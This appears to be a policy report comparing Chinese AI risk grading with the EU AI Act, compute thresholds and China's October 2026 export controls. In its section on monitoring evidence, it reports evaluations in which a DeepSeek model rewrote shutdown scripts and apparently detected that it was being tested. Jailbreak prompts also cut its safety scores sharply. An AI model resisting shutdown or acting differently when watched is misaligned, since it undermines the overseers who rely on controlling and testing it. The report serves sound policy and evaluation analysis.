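- In the green zone, developers can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and must control who gets access.
- In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

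The Hangzhou model's hacking and biology capabilities would be assessed separately, and a red result in either would be enough to stop work. The number of users and the declared purpose wouldn't lower the result. This approach avoids most of the problems with the Framework's three factors and attaches a consequence to each zone. But compliance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores a red line breaks no law.

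When researchers first applied the lines in 2025, they placed all the recent frontier models they tested in the green and yellow zones. That result is now too old to be much evidence about current models.

Newer evidence comes from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which started with 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index for each domain. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which introduced the first results in 2025, reported that risks had risen sharply in all four domains over the previous year.

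In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The announcement came with version 2.0 of the platform, launched in July, so changes in the tests might account for part of the increase, but the direction has been the same since 2025. Crossing the threshold didn't move any model into a different legal tier in China.

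The most detailed results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which was published in November 2026, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. The two agreed in advance that payment would not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, both with and without extra guardrails. It compared the results with those for the model's predecessor and for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

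DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas, and much safer than its predecessor. But it was easy to manipulate, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safeguards. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, the model also rewrote shutdown scripts in 12% of cases, down from 40%.

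The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves in real use, because Concordia AI often saw signs that it had detected the test. The jailbreak results are more useful for grading because they show that the same weights can carry very different risks depending on the protections around them.

This partly supports the Chinese practice of grading applications, because an assessor who looked only at the model would miss the effect of guardrails. But someone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. No application grade covers a private user who does this, so the most dangerous version of the model is the least likely to be graded.

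CAICT also rates models directly. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In tests using plain-language requests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against advanced prompt attacks.

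These ratings come closer to a capability tier than anything in the official grading documents, because a state body tested models for a dangerous ability and ranked them on a scale. But Concordia AI mentions no legal consequence of a "high risk" rating, and CAICT published no tests of biological, chemical or nuclear misuse alongside the ratings.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 but voluntarily held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. It also screened risky requests, monitored what the model was doing and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted there believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

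Z.ai had good reason to delay releasing the weights. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai presented the release as a help to defenders, who can use such a list to fix their software. But an attacker who can run the model on private machines can make a similar list and keep it secret. The delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers have an unrestricted copy.

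Axios instead described the release as part of a trend in which Chinese labs press ahead with cyber skills while some American labs slow down. Both accounts can be right, because Z.ai trained a model that was very good at hacking and then took more care over releasing it than Chinese labs usually had.

No published Chinese rule required Z.ai to wait, and no official threshold determined when it could stop waiting. A competitor with an equally capable model could publish its weights the same day and meet the same legal duties. Other developers show signs of becoming more careful. Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi had curbed cyber offence and that ByteDance had a new safety department. But Asia Society found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of its own. Such labs will probably do what regulators require, which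 doesn't yet include waiting as Z.ai did.

### Whether regulators need a formal tier

One reading of the evidence is that China's rules don't cover frontier capability. A Fudan University report, *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), describes China's approach as regulation by scenario. It also cites experts at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference who argued that risk can grow abruptly once a model's abilities cross certain thresholds, so developers have to address it during research, before deployment. Regulation by scenario can't address risk at that stage, because a model in training is not yet being used in any scenario.

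Regulators' priorities fit this reading. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and politically sensitive content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction. It finds more promise in cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Several people its team spoke to also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less for safety tests.

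On the other reading, Chinese regulators don't need a formal tier. The CAC can hold up a filing, app stores can remove an app within days, and officials can tell a company's managers to wait. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases. She thinks both make sense for a government that expects the AI race to last a decade. Such a government loses little by delaying one model for a few months.

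Standards could also fill the gap quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. They cite the standards on labelling AI-generated content, some of which were in force within nine months of TC260's draft plan. The mandatory standard for agents that TC260 is preparing could include tests for dangerous abilities. Developers can already commission outside safety assessments, as DeepSeek did, and regulators could make them compulsory for the most capable models.

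But the grading standard took ten months just to reach a draft, while the two DeepSeek models that Concordia AI compared appear to have come out less than four months apart, judging by their version numbers (0424 and 0813). A standard that required developers to set and publish their own thresholds would last longer than one with fixed tests, which would need frequent updates.

The second reading is right about the state's power, since few Chinese companies would publish a model after the CAC told them not to. But officials have to know about a model before they can stop it. They learn about public services through filing, and monitoring like Concordia AI's mostly covers models that people can already use. While only the Hangzhou company's engineers have its model, officials would not learn what it can do unless the company volunteered the information or an official asked the right question.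 A formal tier would help mainly by requiring the company to test for specific abilities and report the results while there was still time to act.

Informal direction is also hard for outsiders to check. If the CAC had asked Z.ai to delay releasing its weights, the public record might look the same as if the company had decided alone. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if a Chinese developer announced that it would immediately release the weights of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Developers can't plan around an unpublished limit, and foreign governments can't rely on it.

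## Comparison with the risk tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a single regulation that binds companies throughout the EU. It sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use and treats general-purpose models separately, with a tier for the most capable ones that places duties on their developers. No Chinese rule in force provides such a tier. A tool that screens job applicants ranks high in the EU but would probably rank low in China, while a new chatbot faces stricter checks before launch in China than in the EU.

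### Four tiers and a separate track for models

DLA Piper, like most law firms, describes the EU AI Act as sorting AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Article 5 of the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), prohibits the practices in the top tier, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

From 2 December 2026 the prohibitions also cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers apps designed for this and also bars companies from selling a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. This part of the ban depends on what a system can do, which is unusual among the Act's tiers for systems.

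High-risk systems come next, followed by systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content. A system can have both high-risk and transparency duties. All other systems are minimal risk, and companies have little more than a mild duty to help their staff understand AI.

A general-purpose model falls in the upper tier, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of end users, and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact, though not systemic risk itself, once at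 least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

The hypothetical Hangzhou company, whose model could break into corporate networks and guide difficult work with viruses, would face a different process if it planned to sell the model in the EU. It would have to notify the Commission during training if it knew the run would cross the threshold. It would also have to assess the hacking and biological risks before releasing the weights, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. However, it wouldn't need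 permission to release the model. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model that only the company's own engineers used, since the Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market.

### The postponed timetable

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule.

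| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
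| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products covered by Annex I |

The EU's high-risk tier is law, but its main duties do not apply yet. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. China's filing rules for generative AI are narrower but have applied since 2023.

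The delay resembles the one under China's data law, where legislators also created a tier and companies then waited years for the documents they needed to apply it.

### How an AI system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online edition of the provision, sets out two routes by which AI is classed as high-risk. The first covers products already subject to the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product's safety.

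The second route is Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses is exhaustive, and whether a system falls under it depends on the provider's stated purpose. The Commission can amend the list without a new law.

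A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. An authority may ask for the documentation later.

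The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Its consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the closing date for comments. The guidelines would not bind anyone even in final form. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

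Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't lower a system's tier just by adding a human check. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients, so the hospital assistant described earlier would be high-risk whether it advises a doctor or orders treatment. China's draft grading standard could put those two versions at different levels.

China's method lowers a system's risk grade if a doctor checks its output, even if that check exists only on paper. The EU AI Act sets the tier without giving credit for such a check, then requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

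### Differences in law and priorities

| | EU AI Act | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | One binding regulation, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Binding rules with a single main threshold; non-binding Framework; grading standard still a draft |
| What gets a tier | AI systems, by intended use; general-purpose models | Public services in the binding rules, risks in the Framework, applications in the draft standard |
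| Who assigns it | Legislators list uses, providers apply the list, the Commission designates models | Providers assess their services and the CAC handles filing; companies would grade their own applications |
| Whose interests count | Health, safety and fundamental rights; for models, also public security and society as a whole | Rights of individuals and organisations, social order, public interests and national security |
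| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, records and human oversight; evaluation and incident reports for systemic-risk models | Security assessment, filing and labelling; no separate duties for the five levels |
| Penalties | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices | Depend on the underlying rule, not on an AI grade |

China and the EU differ most in the priority they give national security. It has its own row in China's network and data matrices, and harm to it leads to the highest grades. The EU AI Act exempts AI that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. A European government may worry just as much about an attack on its power grid, but it would have to address much of that risk under other laws.

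The EU also gives more weight than China to harm to one person. If an applicant is turned down for a job because of a biased score, that harm is enough to justify classifying the use as high-risk. In China's network and data matrices, harm to individuals alone never leads to a high grade.

Fines in the EU depend partly on the tier. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties outside the prohibitions. The higher amount applies to larger companies and the lower to small ones. The summary of the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same ceiling for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies it supervises.

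China's fines range from small sums under the companion measures to 5% of turnover for mishandling personal data. A young company with one product may worry more about a delayed filing or removal from an app store than about fines.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 20,000 job applications a year. It buys a tool that scores each CV and shows recruiters the five highest-scoring candidates for each post. Recruiters can overrule it.

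The tool is high-risk in the EU. *Employment*, a European Commission page that accompanies the draft guidelines, includes an almost identical example, which also has a "top 5" list. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters are free to disagree with it, because its scores are a main input to their decisions.

Small changes in the product would change the tier. A tool that only organised CVs into a searchable database would be exempt, and so would one that checked whether a lawyer was on the professional register. A tool that helped applicants rewrite their own CVs wouldn't be on the list, because the employer doesn't control it. The vendor couldn't avoid the tier by selling the ranking tool as several harmless-looking modules, because under the draft guidelines, components with a joint purpose count as a single system.

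From December 2027, the vendor will have to manage the risk of bias, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the tool so that people can oversee it. It will then assess its own compliance. According to the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can require an outside assessment. The EU's high-risk tier therefore relies on companies to judge both their systems' classification and their compliance.

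In China, the same tool would probably not have to be filed under the AI-specific system. The chain uses it internally and doesn't offer it to the public, so the generative AI measures don't apply. If a recruitment website ranked candidates for employers, the algorithm provisions would apply because they cover ranking and filtering. But the site would have to file only if it had public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity, which has little to do with whether it treats applicants fairly.

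Applicants have some protection under the Personal Information Protection Law. Automated decisions must be transparent and fair, and the company must first assess their impact on personal information. People can refuse a decision that seriously affects them if a machine alone made it. That right may not help here, because a recruiter formally makes the choice. None of these duties depends on an AI risk level.

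Under the draft grading standard, the vendor and the supermarket chain would each grade the tool, with bias probably falling in the ethics domain. China Briefing doesn't describe a severity scale, so the level is uncertain. If the final standard followed the network matrix, harm to individual applicants would put the tool at level 1 or 2. A large platform that excluded a whole group from work could arguably harm social order, which would allow level 3 or even 4. The Chinese grade would rise with the scale of the discrimination, while the EU tier would be the same whatever the employer's size.

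### A popular chatbot that can shape political opinion

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot with 60 million monthly users. People ask it for recipes and homework help, but also what to think about taxes and which politicians to trust.

The relevant entry in Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. The company didn't build its chatbot for that purpose. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, another of the European Commission's pages of examples, classifies a party's campaign chatbot and an app that matches voters to parties as high-risk, but not a neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote.

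General chatbots fall between these examples. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy, quotes a passage that excludes general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards", such as a chatbot that says it can't give voting advice. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, and asks the Commission to make the rule explicit.

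That inference is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. If the provider's intended purpose doesn't include a listed use, the system can't be high-risk under Annex III. A company could perhaps avoid the question by making its chatbot decline to recommend a party, which would be easy to do and check. But the entry also requires a link to an election or referendum. A chatbot that gradually changed millions of people's views on immigration between elections could stay outside the high-risk tier, even if it had more political influence than any campaign chatbot.

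Other EU rules partly fill this gap. The chatbot has transparency duties, and the underlying model may be in the systemic-risk tier. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services, also has a tier based on reach. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, the first such designation of an AI chatbot.

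The threshold for designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported 159 million for ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with duties that include assessing and reducing the service's systemic risks, such as effects on elections and public debate. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover.

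The imaginary chatbot also has enough users for this tier, but that alone may not be sufficient. The Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT answers users' questions, including by searching the web. A popular chatbot without web search might not fit the category as easily.

In China, the company would have to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening the chatbot to the public, even if it expected few users. The chatbot's answers would have to pass a test for prohibited content, including political content. Chinese officials would therefore see the service before its launch, whereas the EU designated ChatGPT almost four years after it launched.

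The EU and China also look for different things. The draft EU guidelines treat lawful political persuasion as legitimate, so a political party can use a high-risk chatbot that meets the requirements. The Chinese tests cover, among other things, whether answers violate "core socialist values". A chatbot that refused to discuss politics would be more likely to stay out of the EU's high-risk tier, but its provider would probably still have to file in China.

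The EU and China rank the two systems in opposite order. Under the AI Act's tiers for systems, the CV tool ranks above the general chatbot because it affects a decision about someone's livelihood. In China, the chatbot triggers the main AI duties and the CV tool does not, because regulators are chiefly concerned with services that can influence or organise the public. Including the EU's Digital Services Act in the comparison narrows the gap for the largest chatbots. The gap remains for the CV tool because China has no comparable AI tier in force for it.

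### Is China copying the EU?

Commentators often present China's tiers as a version of the AI Act. China Briefing writes that a graded system with stricter duties at higher levels would resemble the Act's approach, though with a broader idea of harm. DLA Piper went further in 2024, when it saw the EU's model in a proposal to register certain systems, made in version 1.0 of TC260's Framework. But a plan to single out powerful or sensitive systems could have had many other sources.

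Evidence of borrowing from the EU is stronger outside the official grading documents. Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted "high-risk" tiers in 2022, the year after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Several Chinese scholars recommend learning from the EU.

The closest match is the 2024 scholars' draft law by Zhang Linghan and colleagues. It selects foundation models for its critical AI category by compute, parameters and scale of use, which are all criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues published their draft in March 2024, about three months after EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the Act, and probably drew on the European text for this part. Another part of the definition, AI in critical information infrastructure, comes from Chinese security law.

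The official method of sorting things by type and ranking them by harm has Chinese precedents that predate the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The network grading guide had a 2008 edition, the public-opinion test dates from 2018, and the first draft of the Data Security Law ranked data by potential harm in 2020. Chinese regulators therefore didn't need to learn the method from the EU.

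The details of the draft grading standard also suggest the influence of security law. It has five levels, like the network scheme, and the highest result determines the overall grade, as it does for data. An assessor has to estimate how severe each harm would be. Article 6 of the AI Act has no such scale. A provider checks whether its system's use is on a list and then whether an exemption applies. The Chinese draft also rates probability, but that is standard in risk management and does not specifically indicate EU influence.

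Lists and self-assessment are poor evidence of whether China copied the EU, because both sides use them. The lists include China's catalogues of important data and the EU Act's annexes. As for self-assessment, Chinese operators grade their own networks and European providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt. The Digital Omnibus also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act's direct requirements and into machinery law. This is closer to China's reliance on sector rules, but it is weak evidence that the EU copied China.

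The AI Act refers to products, safety components and conformity assessments because it developed from product-safety law. The Chinese documents' references to levels of protection and harm to national security also come from an earlier system. Both governments extended systems that their officials already knew how to run, then had to make special arrangements for AI that didn't fit. For general-purpose models, the EU created a binding tier.

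China Briefing suggests that multinationals may be able to reuse risk registers, impact assessments and monitoring systems from their EU compliance work, but warns them not to assume that the EU and Chinese systems are equivalent. The vendor of the CV tool, for example, could use its European bias tests as evidence in a Chinese assessment, but it couldn't translate "high-risk" into one of China's five levels, because the EU tier doesn't measure how likely or severe the harm is.

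EU influence could become more important if China passes a national AI law. If legislators adopted the critical AI category, Chinese law would have a tier for large models, with criteria similar to those in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act.

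## Training compute as a threshold, abroad and in China

California, New York and South Korea have joined the EU in using training compute to identify the most powerful AI models, though their threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, but it has become a weaker guide to what the model can do. China has no compute threshold in force. Its draft export controls of October 2026 instead identify advanced AI by its capabilities, the data its developers used and, reportedly, the model's size.

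### Estimating training compute

Training compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because developers can estimate it before the model can be tested. They have to book and pay for chips before training starts, so they know roughly how many operations they will use. Among models built with similar methods, more compute has usually meant more capability.

The standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

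"Active" matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

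A second method estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. At full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, its chips could have done about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. If the formula's estimate is right, they ran at about 35% of that speed, which is plausible for a large run. The European Commission's guidelines accept both methods.

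DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading model released in April 2026, activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, according to China AI Dispatch's *the exit*. Training it on the same data as V3 would have taken about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold would have required about 34 trillion tokens, and reaching 10^26 FLOP about 340 trillion. DeepSeek could therefore have trained it on twice as much data as V3 and stayed below the EU threshold.

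The formula covers the main training run but leaves out failed experiments, synthetic data generation and most of the later training that teaches a model to reason. A regulator therefore has to specify which of these count toward the threshold.

### Thresholds in law

| Jurisdiction | Compute | Further condition | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | More than 10^25 | None; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold | Duties apply since August 2025 |
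| California | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology, and a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights | In force since January 2026 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those also above the revenue limit must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A young company with a very capable model and few customers therefore has lighter duties than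 an established one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a minimum training cost for covered models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments replaced these cost tests with the revenue limit, bringing the act closer to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

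South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of AI systems above a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and officials can change a decree more easily than a statute. A system must also meet other conditions, including being state of the art, so a model that used 10^26 operations inefficiently might not qualify.

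The United States has no federal law with a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected the sensible idea that a small specialised model may be more dangerous in its field than a large general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and bills in Congress on frontier AI have not become law.

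### What the count misses

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures this by combining a capability index with data on the compute developers used, then separating gains due to better software from those due to extra compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

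At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is less than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The rate is an average and could easily change, but even with a threefold annual gain, the same capability would fall below the EU threshold in a little over two years.

Some leading models already fall below 10^26, including most of those Anthropic released in 2026, as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A law that used only that figure would treat them the same as a small developer's chatbot.

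Compute is also much harder to measure from outside a company. The developer can count the operations used in training, but outsiders who don't know the number of parameters or tokens have to guess, so a regulator depends on honest reporting or access to the company's records.

Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations training a model, and a competitor uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 10^24 operations. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's skill but falls below every threshold in the table. Adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total would correct for this, but a company that distilled a competitor's model without permission is unlikely to report it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) treats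 both chip restrictions and American action against distillation as threats to Chinese developers, which suggests that distillation has helped them considerably.

Developers also now get more out of a model after the main training run. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with these changes causing the acceleration but doesn't prove it. California's law partly addresses the problem by counting this later training toward its compute threshold.

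None of the laws counts the compute used when people run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or roughly 10^11 operations for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent that writes ten million tokens while looking for a way into a network therefore uses about 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold. Running the agent for longer may determine whether it succeeds, but a regulator could hardly add this compute to the total in advance, because customers decide how long to run it.

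Operations also vary in size. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Chinese developers have made their models more efficient by relaxing some accuracy requirements. One way is to use shorter numbers. A calculation with 4-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one with 32-bit numbers, but each counts as one operation.

### Compute as a first filter

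Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these objections. They would use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, as *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes.

This answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, because their developers only have to submit a notification and run some tests. It doesn't answer the complaint that some models below the threshold are dangerous, since nobody tests those. A threshold of 10^25 should miss fewer of them than one of 10^26, and in the EU the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

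It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Lawmakers who want to cover only the few most advanced models should raise it as the leading companies spend more, but covering every model that could help someone make a biological weapon would mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 within three years to cover the same capability.

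DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. At the same cost per operation, a run of 5 × 10^23 operations would cost less than $1 million, so the lower threshold would cover universities and small companies as well as large laboratories. Most of their models would be harmless, and testing them all would leave evaluators less time for the few dangerous ones.

A better design would require developers to notify the regulator before any training run above a compute threshold, then test the finished model's capabilities. The test results would determine the developer's duties. The regulator would also need a way to cover models below the threshold. For example, once a company had trained one frontier model, the law could require it to test all its later general-purpose models, however little compute they used. This would still miss a new company's first model if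 it was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

### Chinese views on a compute figure

No official Chinese text appears to adopt a training-compute figure or to reject the idea outright. In 2024, version 1.0 of TC260's Framework proposed registering systems above a threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" but did not specify the threshold. The 2024 scholars' draft law by Zhang Linghan and colleagues includes compute in its definition of critical AI but leaves the amount to later standards.

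Other Chinese experts prefer not to use compute at all. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, Cheng Ying would also consider a model's use and number of users, and the CASS model law has no compute test for its negative list.

In mid-2026, officials began to discuss the most capable models more directly, but as a trade issue. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks from June on restricting foreign access to advanced models, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved. The options would have placed tighter restrictions on more capable models, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

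### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November.

Although the additions to the catalogue are still a draft, since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. Registration covers the sale of the technology, a licence to use it abroad and a change to a foreign owner, including deals that had started but not finished. The company mainly has to report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. These items don't include safety test results.

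The ministry's explanations, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) and Xinhua carried, show how the planned treatment varies:

| AI technology or way of supplying it | Planned treatment |
| --- | --- |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Export ban |
| Large models that provide services after training on China's core data | Export ban |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Export ban |
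| AI-assisted discovery of security flaws | Licence |
| Restricted model installed on servers abroad | Licence; automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model that foreigners use through an API, app or website | No licence |

The ministry describes the easier treatment of some exports as an example of classified and graded management. So the method now also applies in trade law, where whether a technology may be exported depends on its grade.

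The draft uses several measures. It classifies malicious-code technology by what it can do, and the agents by their use and performance together. The data standard leaves unclear whether a model takes on the grade of its training data, but under the draft's export ban, a model trained with core data does. A developer could therefore build an ordinary model and still be unable to export it because of the data used to train it.

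The draft reportedly also sets a size threshold of 2 trillion parameters for foundation models. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so both would exceed the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would fall below it.

Size can be a poor proxy for training compute. By the formula, training a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25. The second model uses twenty times as much compute, but only the first exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. A developer could also stay under the threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

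The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) points to another test, a model's rank. Unlike a fixed number, a ranking keeps up with the technology without amendment. It also depends on performance, so an efficient model trained with little compute can still qualify. But a developer can't know a model's rank before training, and the rank falls when competitors overtake the model, even though it remains just as able to help an attacker.

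That matters less if the purpose is to protect a technological lead. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the proposal to competition with Washington. A safety regulator, by contrast, would have to ask whether an old model is still dangerous, and it could well be.

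The ministry also gives safety reasons. It warns that hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and says that controls help keep AI under human control. The exemption for APIs fits these aims only partly. A developer that offers access through an API keeps the weights, and can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. But a criminal who wants help with one attack doesn't need the weights, so API access may be enough.

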